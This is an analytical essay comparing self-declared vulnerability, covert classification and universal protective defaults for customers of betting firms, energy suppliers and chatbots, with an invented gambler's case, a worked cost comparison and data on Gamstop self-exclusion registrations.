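# Self-declared vulnerability and protective defaults as alternatives to covert inference

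## Three ways to protect people whose vulnerability is unknown

Betting companies, energy suppliers, social networks and makers of AI chatbots all have some customers whom their service could easily harm, but they usually do not know which ones. A company can wait for people to tell it they are vulnerable (self-declaration). It can use behaviour or other data to estimate who is at risk, without asking those people or clearly telling them (covert inference, or silent classification). Or it can give every user the same protection from the start (a universal default). Many services combine the three. Opt-in schemes for self-declaration are the oldest well-documented form, dating back to at least the late 1980s.

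### One gambler, two services

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Colin is 43 and works in a warehouse. Most nights after midnight he bets on football and plays online slots on his phone. He owes about £9,000 on two credit cards and an overdraft, and for the past month he has been asking a chatbot how to manage the repayments. The betting company doesn't know about his debts, and he has mentioned the betting to the chatbot once or twice, in passing.

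If both companies rely on self-declaration, nothing changes until Colin acts. He could self-exclude, which means making a binding request that the betting company refuse him service for a fixed period, such as a year. In Great Britain, a national scheme called Gamstop lets him make this request to all licensed online betting companies at once. He could also tell the chatbot that he is trying to stop and wants no help with bets. The forms may be short, but he first has to decide, possibly at one in the morning, that he needs them.

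Covert inference doesn't require Colin to do anything. The betting company's software scores his account for risk based on his late hours and rising deposits, and the company stops sending him bonus offers. The chatbot company runs his messages through a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and the chatbot answers him more cautiously. Colin may benefit from both without knowing about either. But a nurse who places small bets after a late shift fits part of the same pattern, and if the software misclassifies her, she cannot correct a judgement she doesn't know about.

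With universal defaults, the betting company puts a monthly deposit limit on every new account, and the chatbot doesn't suggest gambling to anyone as a way out of debt. Neither company needs to know anything about Colin. But the limit also applies to the nurse, and a limit that most customers would tolerate may be too high to help Colin much.

Colin's passing remarks to the chatbot are harder to classify. If he writes that he cannot control his gambling, he has declared a vulnerability. If he asks how to merge two card debts and adds that he has been losing on the slots lately, he has only stated a fact, and the company would have to infer that he is vulnerable. Chatbot conversations probably contain many more of these half-disclosures than betting accounts do.

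### Vulnerability as a situation

The sense of vulnerability that fits Colin is a raised risk of harm in a given situation. The risk can come from the person, their circumstances or the design of the service, and it can be temporary. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has used a similar idea since 2013. It considers customers vulnerable when their circumstances combine with features of the market to make them much less able than a typical customer to protect their own interests, much more likely to suffer harm, or likely to suffer worse harm. In its *Review of the Priority Services Register* (2014), Ofgem concluded that vulnerability is about people's situations rather than the individual, and may be transitory. In its *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy Refresh* (2024), it proposed keeping the definition because a more prescriptive one would not reflect the many situations customers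 face. Some respondents wanted it to be closer to the definition used by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, but Ofgem kept its own deliberately broad.

The FCA names four drivers of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement or job loss, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, for instance with money or reading. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) lists addiction under health and over-indebtedness under resilience, so Colin may well show two of the four, though he might have shown neither three years earlier. The FCA describes a spectrum of risk that includes every customer. Its surveys found that 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020 and 53% that October, during the pandemic.

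Those figures are a problem for any scheme that depends on a list of vulnerable people. The list would include about half the adult population, including people who never come to harm, and parts of it would soon be out of date. The FCA also warns that people may not want the label "vulnerable" and suggests that firms avoid it when they talk to customers. Colin might gladly accept a deposit limit but refuse to tick a box that describes him as vulnerable.

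### Where the three approaches divide and mix

A third party can declare someone's vulnerability, as when a parent switches on a filter, a daughter registers her father with his energy supplier, or a wife asks a casino to bar her husband. This can reach people who would never sign up themselves, but the third party may be mistaken or hostile. Nowatzki and Williams (2002), in *Casino Self-Exclusion Programmes*, noted that some European casinos let families impose bans, and that similar bans in Australia had limited success and raised fears of malicious applications. Colin's sister may know about his debts and be right to worry, but she may also be quarrelling with him over money.

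A default can cover everyone or only one group, most often under-18s. The two feel much the same to a teenager who is covered, but they differ greatly for the company, because a group default requires someone to establish who belongs to the group. For children, this means age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, whether by declaration, estimation or documents. Such a default uses age in place of vulnerability because age is easier to establish. It may therefore require Colin, who is 43, to prove his age without protecting him.

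Customers can change some defaults but not others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, uses "default" only for rules that people may opt out of. He contrasts these with mandatory rules, such as the ban on racial discrimination at work, which employees cannot waive. The term "universal default" covers both, so it includes a deposit limit that Colin can raise in two taps and a cap on slot-machine stakes that no customer can raise. Colin has a stronger motive than most customers to raise the limit, so the two may differ a great deal for him. A company can also delay an increase, so that a request he makes at one in the morning takes effect the following evening, if he still wants it.

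Sunstein also compared three approaches, which partly overlap with the three here: one default for everybody, personalised defaults, and "active choosing", in which everyone has to make a decision. Self-declaration is usually weaker than active choosing, because the company takes silence as a no. In Sunstein's terms, an opt-in safeguard is a default for everybody, with the protection off. Defaults can have a large effect. About 12% of people in Germany, where donors must opt in, consent to organ donation, compared with 99.9% in Austria, where the law presumes consent, and Sunstein attributes the gap to the default. A betting site would be using active choosing if it made every new customer pick a deposit limit before the first bet, with "none" among the options. Colin would then face the question before he had any losses to chase.

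A company can infer vulnerability openly. The betting company could write to Colin that he is playing later and depositing more than he did in the spring, and ask whether he would like a limit. The score behind the message may be as wrong as a secret one, but he can reply that he has changed shifts. Disclosing the assessment deep in a privacy policy would not give him that chance, since few people in his position would learn of it there.

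A mixed design is also possible, in which a person opts in to a response that background detection later triggers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one that lets an adult name someone the company may alert if its automated systems and human reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. A gambling version might let Colin agree, while he is calm, that the company will lock his account for the night whenever its software detects that he is chasing losses. He would know about the inference and would have asked for it. The design still does not protect people who never opt in.

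Holland Casino, which runs the Dutch casinos, used the reverse order, in which detection could come first and any declaration afterwards. Its computer system registered every visit and could report a sudden rise in someone's visits as a possible sign of compulsive gambling. Staff talked to visitors about their gambling, and such a report could prompt a conversation. A visitor could ask for a ban or for a limit of eight visits a month.

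### Early opt-in schemes

The first formal casino self-exclusion programme began in Manitoba in 1989, when Canada's first permanent, year-round casino opened. According to Nowatzki and Williams, Holland Casino followed in 1990, a tribal casino in Connecticut in 1994, and Missouri, with the first state-wide programme, in 1996. Typically, a gambler filled in a form and had a photograph taken, the casino removed the name from its mailing lists, and security guards were supposed to recognise the face at the door. Bans ran from six months to a lifetime. Dutch casinos checked identity documents at the entrance instead, which made a ban much harder to evade.

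Utility registers grew out of special services for older and disabled customers. By 1989 British Gas had a code of practice on these services, as its authorisation to supply gas required (*British Gas Service Objectives*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament). In 1990 the MP Simon Hughes asked whether particularly vulnerable people would have an opportunity to "register that vulnerability", themselves or through someone else (Hansard, *British Gas Disconnections*). Five years later a minister told the House of Commons that about 1 million customers received the special services, at a cost of about £30 million, and that a coming law would oblige every gas supplier to offer them (Hansard, 1995). The lists that suppliers went on to keep became the Priority Services Register. In an early survey, for Ofgem's *Priority Service Research Project* (2003), 76% of eligible people had not heard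 of it.

The V-chip, a product of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, made parental controls national in the United States. The chip reads a rating code that broadcasters send with the television signal. A parent enters a password and chooses which ratings are acceptable, and the chip blocks the rest. Its use is "entirely optional" (Congressional Research Service, 2007). This is third-party declaration, since the parent decides for the child.

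The same Act included both protection on request and protection for all. Parts of the picture or sound from scrambled pornography channels sometimes leaked into homes that had not paid for them. Section 504 required cable operators to fully block a channel, free, for any subscriber who asked. Section 505 required them to fully block sexually explicit channels for every non-paying home, or show them only when children were unlikely to be watching. For more than a year, while a court order kept section 505 from taking effect, fewer than 0.5% of cable subscribers asked for blocking. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc* (2000) nevertheless struck section 505 down. It held that the few requests did not prove that blocking on request had failed, because few parents may have known of the option and those who did may not have thought the leak a serious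 problem. Low sign-up for other protections offered on request could have the same two explanations.

### Counting who is protected

Take-up, the share of eligible people who use a safeguard, depends heavily on who counts as eligible. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) found that 7% of all American parents had used a V-chip. Only 40% of parents had a television with one, and 17% of those parents had used it. More than half of the owners did not know they had the chip, but among those who did, about a third had used it. The 7% figure measures how many families the device reaches, while the figure of about a third better indicates whether parents want it once they know they have it.

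Coverage is the share of vulnerable people whom a safeguard protects. It can fall well short of take-up, because signing up does not guarantee protection. Among 53 Québec gamblers who returned to renew a self-exclusion, 36% said they had entered the casino during the earlier ban, a median of six times. People who return to renew may not be typical of everyone who signs. Measuring coverage also requires an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. Nowatzki and Williams divided the number of self-exclusion contracts in Canada by survey estimates of problem gambling and concluded that between 0.4% and 1.5% of problem gamblers used the programmes. Some provinces had supplied the number of current contracts and others every contract ever signed, so the range mixes two measures. They cite a figure of 40% for the Netherlands, but it comes from a sample of 50 problem gamblers and includes people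 whom casino staff had approached as well as people who had asked for a ban or a limit.

Classifiers also make errors. They can class someone as vulnerable who isn't, as with the nurse (a false positive), or miss someone who is (a false negative). A false negative could easily happen to Colin if he spread his betting over four companies and none of them saw much of it. If a company lowers the score at which it steps in, it will generally catch more people like Colin but also wrongly flag more people like the nurse. How much these errors matter depends on their consequences. An unneeded message about a helpline takes the nurse a few seconds to read, whereas a frozen account could prevent her from using her own money.

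### What the evidence has to settle

To compare these approaches, researchers need to know who signs up when a safeguard is optional, and whether those people are the ones at greatest risk or merely the best informed. They also need to know whom each approach misses, whether because people never declare a vulnerability or because a classifier fails to identify them.

The hardest question is whether protecting everyone removes the need to profile anyone. For some protections it clearly does. A chatbot that never recommends gambling as a way out of debt does not need to know who is asking. Deposit limits are more difficult. A limit low enough to help Colin will annoy customers who can afford to lose more, and if they can raise it by proving their income, the company is assessing individuals again.

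## The arguments for each approach, with a worked comparison

### Leaving the decision to the person

Self-declaration leaves the decision with the person who has to live with it. Colin knows things about his gambling that no betting company can see, such as whether the £200 he lost on Tuesday was rent money and whether he wants to stop. If he hasn't asked for a limit, he may have his reasons. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge (a mild push, such as a default, that leaves them free to choose otherwise) may well have good reasons and may know best how to live their own lives. The same argument applies to people who never sign up for a safeguard, but less strongly, because many have never heard of the scheme and so haven't decided against it.

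A company that waits for declarations also has no reason to study customers who don't make one. The legal scholar Julie Cohen (2013) argues that freedom from corporate and state surveillance is a foundation of informed citizenship and the capacity to innovate. If she is right, scanning customers for vulnerability can do harm even when it classifies everyone correctly. Users who suspect that a chatbot scores their messages for signs of distress may stop asking it about debt or drinking, and some of those who stop will be people the company hoped to help.

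Labelling people as vulnerable can also harm them. In medical research, ethics committees have often treated whole groups, such as people with mental illness, as vulnerable. According to *Shared decision making in mental health*, such rigid labels can bring stigma and overprotection, and may lead researchers to exclude the group from studies. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* examines one such case, the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research in poorer countries. Excluding patients to protect them leaves doctors knowing less about their illnesses.

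The philosopher Florencia Luna proposes thinking of vulnerability in layers instead. As *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* summarises her view, a layer is a disposition to come to harm in a particular context, and it takes effect only when triggered. People can gain and lose layers. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells one of her examples, in which a woman is vulnerable because her country limits her reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman, and is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, Luna adds that one layer can set off others, which she calls a cascade. Colin's debts and his habit of chasing losses could be two layers, and a bonus offer at one in the morning could be the trigger. If he then misses a card payment, the penalty fee gives him another loss to chase.

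Lists of groups capture vulnerability poorly. Researchers in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam wanted to recruit the people COVID-19 had left most vulnerable, but did not know in advance who those people were. They report in *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* that the local informants they asked often gave them a list of groups, which may have led them to miss people.

Luna's argument counts against many registers as well as covert classifiers. A form that asks Colin to confirm that he is a vulnerable customer gives him a label as fixed as any classifier's score, even though he applies it himself. He could instead declare a need, such as having his bets blocked after midnight, which the company can act on without knowing his reason.

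The case for declaration assumes that people can speak up. *Privacy's Trust Gap* criticises a similar assumption in privacy policy, which treats people as isolated individuals waiting to exercise control. Such control suits a customer with time and a clear head. Someone in the middle of a gambling binge or a psychotic episode may have neither, and a woman whose violent partner reads her messages may be unable to ask for help safely.

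### Attention to unspoken needs

The political theorist Joan Tronto argues that care begins with noticing such people. *Defining Care* (Tronto, 2008), an excerpt from a 1993 book, divides care into four phases. "Caring about" means noticing a need and judging that someone should meet it, which often requires imagining oneself in another person's position. "Taking care of" means accepting responsibility for the need, "care-giving" is the hands-on work, and "care-receiving" is the recipient's response. Attentiveness is the moral quality that belongs to "caring about", and without it the other phases never begin. On this view, a betting company fails Colin if it sees his deposits triple and does nothing because he hasn't filled in a form.

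Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, extends the argument to organisations. She warns against reducing care to hands-on work and wants institutions to name who notices needs and who takes responsibility for them, so that neither role is overlooked. A company that offers only an opt-in form has not assigned anyone to notice needs.

But Tronto's theory also supplies most of the objections to noticing people in secret. She includes care-receiving because carers can misjudge a need, and only the person's response shows whether they have met it. For example, a volunteer may find it quicker to feed a woman with limited mobility who would rather feed herself. Colin can't give that kind of response to a score he doesn't know about. Tronto also counts paternalism, in which carers assume they know better than the people they care for, among the standing dangers of care. She thinks an institution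 that presumes needs are fixed will probably do harm. Her theory therefore gives much more support to a company that notices Colin's late nights and asks him about them than to one that silently classifies him.

The philosopher Pip Seton Bennett would probably be more lenient. Bennett rejects the claim, found in the work of Tronto and fellow care ethicists Nel Noddings and Eva Feder Kittay, that an action counts as caring only if the person cared for recognises it as such. If Bennett is right, a company could care for Colin by quietly dropping his bonus offers. But without his answer, it would have no good way to learn that it had misjudged him.

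A further worry is the abuse of power. Jesenková (2025) notes in *The Relationship of Care and Power* that, according to feminist theories of care, the dependence and inequality in caring relationships always make abuse possible. A betting company could use the same score to spare Colin its bonus offers or to target him with them. Tronto keeps care mostly separate from protection, which starts from a threat and can become self-serving when the protector helps to create the danger. She has armies in mind, but a betting company is in a similar position because it profits from the losses that its software looks for.

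### Protection for everyone

Both declaration and inference divide customers into vulnerable people and the rest. The legal theorist Martha Fineman rejects that division. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), she turned attention from particular groups to the institutions through which a society manages vulnerabilities that everyone shares. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), she describes vulnerability as universal and constant, because anyone's body and circumstances can change at any time and everyone depends on other people and institutions. She objects to the phrase "vulnerable populations" and to comparisons of who is more vulnerable than whom. She accepts that people differ in their bodies and social positions, but she would examine the social arrangements before the individuals.

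Her sense of the word is much wider than a raised risk of harm in a given situation, and it makes the nurse as vulnerable as Colin. But one of her complaints about the law applies directly to consumer services. She objects that the law often treats two parties as equals when they plainly are not, as with employment contracts or standard terms that a company writes and a customer can only accept. Fineman would have the state ask whether the terms of these relationships are just. For betting, this suggests asking whether the product is safe for whoever opens an account before asking which customers are fragile. However, she does not prescribe universal defaults or any other specific response.

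The information-law scholar Natali Helberger and her co-authors argued in 2022 that digital markets can make any consumer vulnerable, because companies collect data on behaviour, test many versions of a choice and can find the moment when someone is most likely to give in. Gianclaudio Malgieri, a scholar of data protection law, has applied Luna's layers to the people whose data companies process, and treats the processing as a possible source of vulnerability. If a company's design creates the risk, the company can change it. For example, it could stop sending bonus offers to anybody after midnight, without finding out who would have taken them.

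*A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* warns, however, that vulnerability becomes too vague to mean anything when the term is used too broadly. A concept that covers everyone cannot help a company with three debt advisers decide whom they should ring first.

Economists have defended a similar policy with different reasoning. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) argued for "asymmetric paternalism", which brings large benefits to people who make mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the present, and costs other people little or nothing. Their basic test multiplies the benefit to each person who errs by the share of people who err, then subtracts the cost to each other person multiplied by the share of others. It also accounts for the expense of running the policy and any change in firms' profits. If one customer in 50 errs, the benefit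 to that customer must exceed 49 times the cost to each of the others, before those adjustments.

An opt-out helps a policy pass this test. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, points out that a rule requiring airbags has to apply to all car sales or none, so it harms buyers who would have been better off spending the money on a trip. If they could decline the airbags, they would bear only the trouble of declining.

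Critics doubt that opt-outs last. An essay in Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online debate journal, argues that a series of small steps can shift what people regard as the reasonable middle. Banning smoking on aeroplanes once seemed to be the middle, then banning it in bars and restaurants did, and some cities have gone further. A savings scheme with an opt-out could become compulsory in the same way. Sunstein observes that George Loewenstein, who helped develop asymmetric paternalism, now seems to favour coercive paternalism, which hints at a similar shift among the economists themselves. But Sunstein also allows that very strong evidence can justify a mandate, in which case the move from default to mandate might be correct.

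Tronto objects to standardised care itself, so an opt-out does not answer her objection. She describes a frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to move into assisted living because the homes in her area won't accept her dog. A uniform monthly deposit limit may suit Colin just as badly if his problem is how much he bets in one bad night.

### Universal precautions

Medicine has the clearest working example of protecting people without identifying who poses a risk. In the early 1980s, American hospitals took special care with the blood of patients they knew or suspected were infected. As HIV spread, the Centers for Disease Control recommended in 1987 that staff treat every patient's blood as potentially infectious. A medical history and an examination could not reliably reveal who carried the virus, and a recently infected patient could still test negative. Staff who wore gloves for every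 blood sample no longer needed to know which patients were infected, and wearing them revealed nothing about the patient.

In 2010 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality applied the same idea to reading, in a toolkit that advises clinics to assume that any patient may struggle to understand health information. Staff use plain words with everyone and ask patients to explain in their own words what they will do at home, a technique called teach-back. Patients who read badly don't have to say so, and good readers lose perhaps a minute.

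The comparison with gloves fails in three ways. The hospital buys the gloves and its staff wear them, largely for their own protection, so the patient gives up nothing, whereas a deposit limit restricts the customers themselves, including the many who gain nothing from it. Colin also has a strong motive to raise his limit, while a patient has no reason to remove a doctor's gloves. Finally, the same gloves work for every patient, but under a limit of £500 a month, one customer could still be ruined while another never reaches it.

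Under American guidance since 1996, hospitals have combined standard precautions for every patient with extra ones, such as a room with controlled airflow, for patients with known or suspected infections such as tuberculosis. Gloves don't treat infections, so a patient with HIV still needs a diagnosis to get the right drugs. Similarly, a chatbot can refuse to give anyone instructions for self-harm, but it can't answer every homework question as though the user were in crisis, so it has to pick up some sign from the conversation. Teach-back may be a better model than infection control, because staff ask everyone the same open question and the answers show who needs more help.

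### A worked comparison

All the figures in this example are invented. A service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 20,000 are vulnerable. Its opt-in safeguard reaches 10% of the vulnerable users, and nobody else signs up. Its classifier flags 80% of vulnerable users (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity). If the service instead turns the protection on for everyone, 20% of vulnerable users and 30% of the others switch it off.

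| Approach | Vulnerable people protected | Vulnerable people not protected | Other people with the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 2,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Classifier | 16,000 | 4,000 | 49,000 |
| Universal default with an opt-out | 16,000 | 4,000 | 686,000 |

Only 16,000 of the classifier's 65,000 flags are right, or about one in four, even though it catches 80% of vulnerable people and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. This is because vulnerable people are rare in this population. The default protects as many vulnerable people as the classifier and labels nobody. Its drawback is that 686,000 people keep a protection they don't need, and 298,000 people (4,000 of them vulnerable) go to the trouble of switching it off.

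Four costs decide between the two:

- c is the cost to one person of an unneeded protection.
- s is the cost of switching it off.
- e is the added harm that a wrong label does to one person.
- p is the privacy cost of scanning one person.

The default costs 686,000c + 298,000s. The classifier costs 49,000c + 49,000e + 1,000,000p, because everyone whom it wrongly flags gets both the unneeded protection and the label, and because it has to scan every user. The benefits cancel out, since each approach protects 16,000 vulnerable people. Taking 49,000c from both sides, the default is better when:

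**637,000c + 298,000s < 49,000e + 1,000,000p**

If scanning did no harm to privacy, it would be worse than protective defaults only if one wrong label did more harm than 13 unneeded protections and about six switch-offs combined. If wrong labels were harmless and switching off a protection were no burden, scanning would be worse only if the privacy harm of a scan exceeded about 64% of the harm of an unneeded protection.

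Suppose the protection is a deposit limit, and that over a year c is £2, s is £1, e is £10 and p is 5 pence. The left side comes to £1,572,000 and the right side to £540,000, so the classifier is better by about £1 million. Now suppose the protection is a line about free debt advice that a chatbot adds to its answers about borrowing. If c is 1 penny, s is 2 pence, e is £1 and p is still 5 pence, the left side comes to £12,330 and the right side to £99,000, so the default is better by about £87,000.

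e depends on what the company does with a flag, and would be far larger for a frozen account than for a helpline message. *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* draws on a term for this kind of harm from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and colleagues, who call vulnerability "pathogenic" when it can result from the help itself. The loss of privacy is harder to measure. If Cohen is right that surveillance damages citizenship, the loss is partly public, and asking each user what a scan is worth to them will understate it.

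Adding up costs this way also treats a £10 harm to one person as equal to a 1-penny harm to each of 1,000 people. The default spreads its costs thinly, while the classifier concentrates much of its cost on 49,000 people who have done nothing to deserve it. Anyone who thinks harm is worse when it is concentrated should give e extra weight.

### Changing the inputs

Raising the classifier's specificity to 99% reduces the number of people it wrongly flags from 49,000 to 9,800, and about 62% of its flags are then correct. At that specificity, the default is better only when 676,200c + 298,000s is less than 9,800e + 1,000,000p. The privacy term stays the same, but it could grow if the company had to collect more data to reach that accuracy.

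The number of vulnerable users affects how often a flag is right, but the harm of a wrong label must still outweigh that of 13 unneeded protections. This ratio stays the same because both harms fall only on people who are not vulnerable, so they grow or shrink together with the size of that group. If 200,000 users were vulnerable instead of 20,000, four flags in five would be right. If only 2,000 were vulnerable, as might be true of a rare crisis, about one flag in 32 would be right.

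The comparison changes much more when the two approaches protect different numbers of people. The formula then includes b, the benefit of protecting one vulnerable person.

| Change to the example | The default is better when |
|---|---|
| Half of vulnerable people switch the default off | 637,000c + 304,000s + 6,000b < 49,000e + 1,000,000p |
| The classifier finds only half of vulnerable people | 637,000c + 298,000s < 49,000e + 1,000,000p + 6,000b |
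| Nobody can switch the default off | 931,000c < 49,000e + 1,000,000p + 4,000b |

Colin's motive to raise his limit makes it plausible that many vulnerable people would switch a default off, at least in gambling. But a classifier may also miss half the people it should find. If it does, the default is better at the deposit-limit prices once protecting a vulnerable person is worth more than £172. If nobody can switch the protection off, the default is better whenever a scan costs a person about as much as the unneeded protection does, even if b and e are zero.

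Either approach could still be worse than opt-in. Each protects 14,000 more vulnerable people than the opt-in safeguard, which has no cost in this example. At the deposit-limit prices, the classifier is worth its costs if b is above about £46, and the default only if b is above about £119. If protecting someone were worth £30, the company should stay with opt-in.

The company could also start with the default and scan only the 298,000 people who switch it off. If the classifier works as well on them as on everyone else, it would find 3,200 of the 4,000 vulnerable people in that group and wrongly flag 14,700 others, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. Together, the default and the classifier would protect 19,200 vulnerable people and leave 702,000 users unscanned. Hospitals follow a similar order, starting with standard precautions and then adding special ones.

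Profiling is unnecessary when a protection barely inconveniences other people, works at the same strength for everyone and stays on for those who need it. A chatbot's refusal to recommend gambling as a way out of debt meets these conditions. Some individual assessment is hard to avoid when the protection burdens others, has to suit the person or is in short supply. If the protection were a phone call from a debt adviser, the default would require 702,000 calls, the classifier 65,000 and the opt-in scheme 2,000. Even then, the company could tell people about the assessment or let them ask for the call.

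### When silence becomes informative

These sums assume that a company learns nothing from people who stay silent. In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) uses an old example from economics to explain how silence can reveal information. A buyer looks at a closed crate that holds at most 100 oranges. The seller may keep quiet about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will disclose the number to get the full price. The buyer then assumes that any silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 discloses too, and so on down to the seller with one.

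Peppet, a legal scholar, feared that privacy would unravel in the same way. The American insurer Progressive was offering drivers up to 25% off their premiums for carrying a monitor in the car. Careful drivers gain most by accepting, so insurers may come to treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving.

People with something good to reveal start this process, so a register of vulnerable people would not set it off directly, but a deposit limit could. Suppose customers can lift the limit by sending in payslips, and 90% of the 980,000 who are not vulnerable do so, while no vulnerable customer does. The limit then still applies to 98,000 people who are not vulnerable and 20,000 who are. About one in six of these remaining customers is vulnerable, compared with one in 50 at the start. The company now has a crude way to classify customers without scanning their behaviour, and it may begin to treat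 the nurse as a risk because she never got round to uploading her payslip.

As more vulnerable people declare themselves, silence becomes better evidence that a customer is not vulnerable. If 10% of the 20,000 sign up, 1.8% of the silent customers are vulnerable, which is hardly different from the original 2%. If 90% sign up, the figure falls to 0.2%, and a company might reasonably conclude that a silent customer needs no protection. The 2,000 vulnerable people who had not registered could then be worse off than before, because the company would market to them less cautiously.

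Peppet describes four limits on unravelling. Disclosure may be too burdensome, the other side may not know whether a silent person has the information, the other side may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence, or social norms may discourage disclosure. For instance, at American colleges that made SAT scores optional for admission, women and African-American applicants were more likely to withhold reasonably good scores, possibly because they shared a view that the test was unfair. Peppet expects these limits to protect privacy less as disclosure becomes less burdensome.

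Rules against asking for information do little, because people with good answers volunteer them. Peppet prefers rules against using the information, such as the 2008 US law that bars health insurers from using genetic information. He concedes that such rules are paternalistic, and hard to pass because people who would gain by disclosing have reason to oppose them. Such a rule could forbid a gambling company from treating Colin's failure to self-exclude as evidence that he is coping, or the nurse's missing payslip as evidence that she isn't coping.

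## Sign-up records: gambling self-exclusion and priority service registers

The worked comparison assumed that an opt-in safeguard reaches 10% of vulnerable people. Canadian casinos' early self-exclusion programmes reached only roughly 1% of problem gamblers. Gamstop and the registers that British energy companies keep have probably done better.

### How Gamstop works

When Gamstop opened in 2018, it covered only the companies that had connected their websites to it. According to Sonnet, a consultancy that evaluated the scheme, connection became compulsory in April 2020 for every online company with a licence from the Gambling Commission, the British regulator. Registration is free. If Colin signed up tonight, it would work like this:

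1. He enters his name, date of birth, address, email and phone number on Gamstop's website.
2. He chooses to exclude himself for six months, one year or five years, or for five years with automatic renewal.
3. Licensed companies compare their customers' details with the register. If Colin's details match, they refuse his bets and stop sending him marketing.
4. He cannot cancel early. When his term ends, the block stays in place until he asks Gamstop to remove it, for up to seven more years.

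Because of the last step, Colin stays protected if he does nothing after registering, whereas doing nothing before he registered left him unprotected. The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusions from April 2025 to 2026* counts people in the extra period as actively self-excluded because companies must still turn them away.

The matching relies on personal details, so Colin could try to bet in someone else's name. Gamstop's annual review for 2024 describes a woman who registered herself so that her partner, who had a gambling problem, could not use her details. Other users had registered to exclude a friend or relative, an unofficial form of third-party declaration.

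Many people who sign up to Gamstop choose its longest exclusion, five years. The share was 45% in 2024, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gamstop surpasses half a million UK registrations*, and 47% in late 2025, according to SBC News' *Gamstop data suggests youth more conscious about gambling*. Gamstop introduced automatic renewal in December 2024, and within about a year more than half of those choosing five years also chose automatic renewal. Under-25s are more cautious about long exclusions, and 38% of them choose six months.

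### Growth in registrations

By the end of 2024, 532,484 people had registered, and 466,726 of them still had an active exclusion. In July 2025, SBC News' *GAMSTOP says UK public well aware of problem gambling risks* reported more than 600,000 registrations and about 525,000 active exclusions. A year later, Gamstop (2026) reported 614,738 active exclusions. Registrations in the first half of 2026 were 16% higher than a year earlier, and the 12,236 registrations in May were a monthly record.

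During the 2026 World Cup, self-exclusion registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. Gamstop saw the same pattern around earlier tournaments. Colin may be least likely to register during the match he is betting on, when he most needs the block.

Far fewer people exclude themselves from in-person gambling than from online gambling. The betting-shop scheme had 9,075 active exclusions in the year to April 2026, and the casino scheme had 12,445. Until recently, people had to join the betting-shop scheme by phone, which may have put some off. Online gambling is also available all day at home, so people may feel a greater need to block it. A Gamstop exclusion does not stop Colin from gambling in a betting shop.

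### How many problem gamblers Gamstop could cover

The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* uses nine questions to score each person from 0 to 27, with 8 or more classed as problem gambling. In 2025, 2.4% of adults, or about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more, and 3.5% scored between 3 and 7, the moderate-risk range. If all 614,738 people with an active Gamstop exclusion were among the 1.3 million, the scheme would cover 47% of problem gamblers.

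Gamstop's real coverage must be lower if the survey is right. Some registrants, like the woman protecting her details, have never had a gambling problem. Others had one years ago and haven't asked Gamstop to remove the block. Some still gamble on sites outside the scheme.

Gamstop's successes also distort the ratio. Someone who stopped gambling two years ago because of the block would no longer score as a problem gambler but would still be on the register. If everyone on the register were in that position, about 1.9 million people would need protection rather than 1.3 million, and coverage would be 32%.

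The number of problem gamblers is in dispute. SBC News (2026) gives a rate of 1%, from the 2024 National Health Service (NHS) Health Survey for England. In Racing Post's *Industry body reiterates concerns that official statistics for gambling produce 'inflated' figures*, the Betting and Gaming Council, which represents the industry, cites 0.7% from the latest NHS survey. The table applies each rate to the roughly 54 million adults in Great Britain, although the NHS figures are for England only.

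| Estimated rate of problem gambling | Problem gamblers | Active Gamstop exclusions as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (top of the Commission's margin of error) | 1.5 million | 41% |
| 2.4% (the Commission's estimate) | 1.3 million | 47% |
| 1.9% (bottom of the margin) | 1.0 million | 60% |
| 1% (NHS survey, as reported by SBC News) | 540,000 | 113% |
| 0.7% (NHS survey, as cited by the industry) | 380,000 | 162% |

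Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so if the NHS figures are closer to the truth, many people on the register are not currently problem gamblers, and the ratio sets no useful limit on coverage. The Commission accepts that a survey about gambling can attract too many gamblers, but also cites research showing people report fewer problems when an interviewer is present. Its own estimate has stayed between 2.4% and 2.7% over three years while Gamstop has grown quickly, so a rising share of problem gamblers may be signing up.

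Coverage is much lower in the American figures, even on a generous reading. Illinois has nearly 16,000 people on its self-exclusion list, about 4% of the estimated number of adults in the state with a gambling problem (383,000). CBS News' *Illinois regulators propose expansion to self-exclusion program for compulsive gamblers* describes a much harder process than Gamstop's. Applicants must go in person to one of 32 sites, half of which are casinos, and exclude themselves for at least five years. The list doesn't cover the state's more than 50,000 slot machines outside casinos. Regulators have proposed more ways to enrol and terms as short as six months. Gamstop's experience supports offering both long and short terms, since nearly half of its registrants want five years but many younger ones do not.

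### What happens after people register

The research company Ipsos evaluated Gamstop between April and June 2024. It interviewed 40 people and sent a survey to 175,000 users, of whom 4,651 replied. Of those who replied, 75% no longer gambled online and almost half no longer gambled at all. More than one in four still reported a very negative effect on their finances or mental health.

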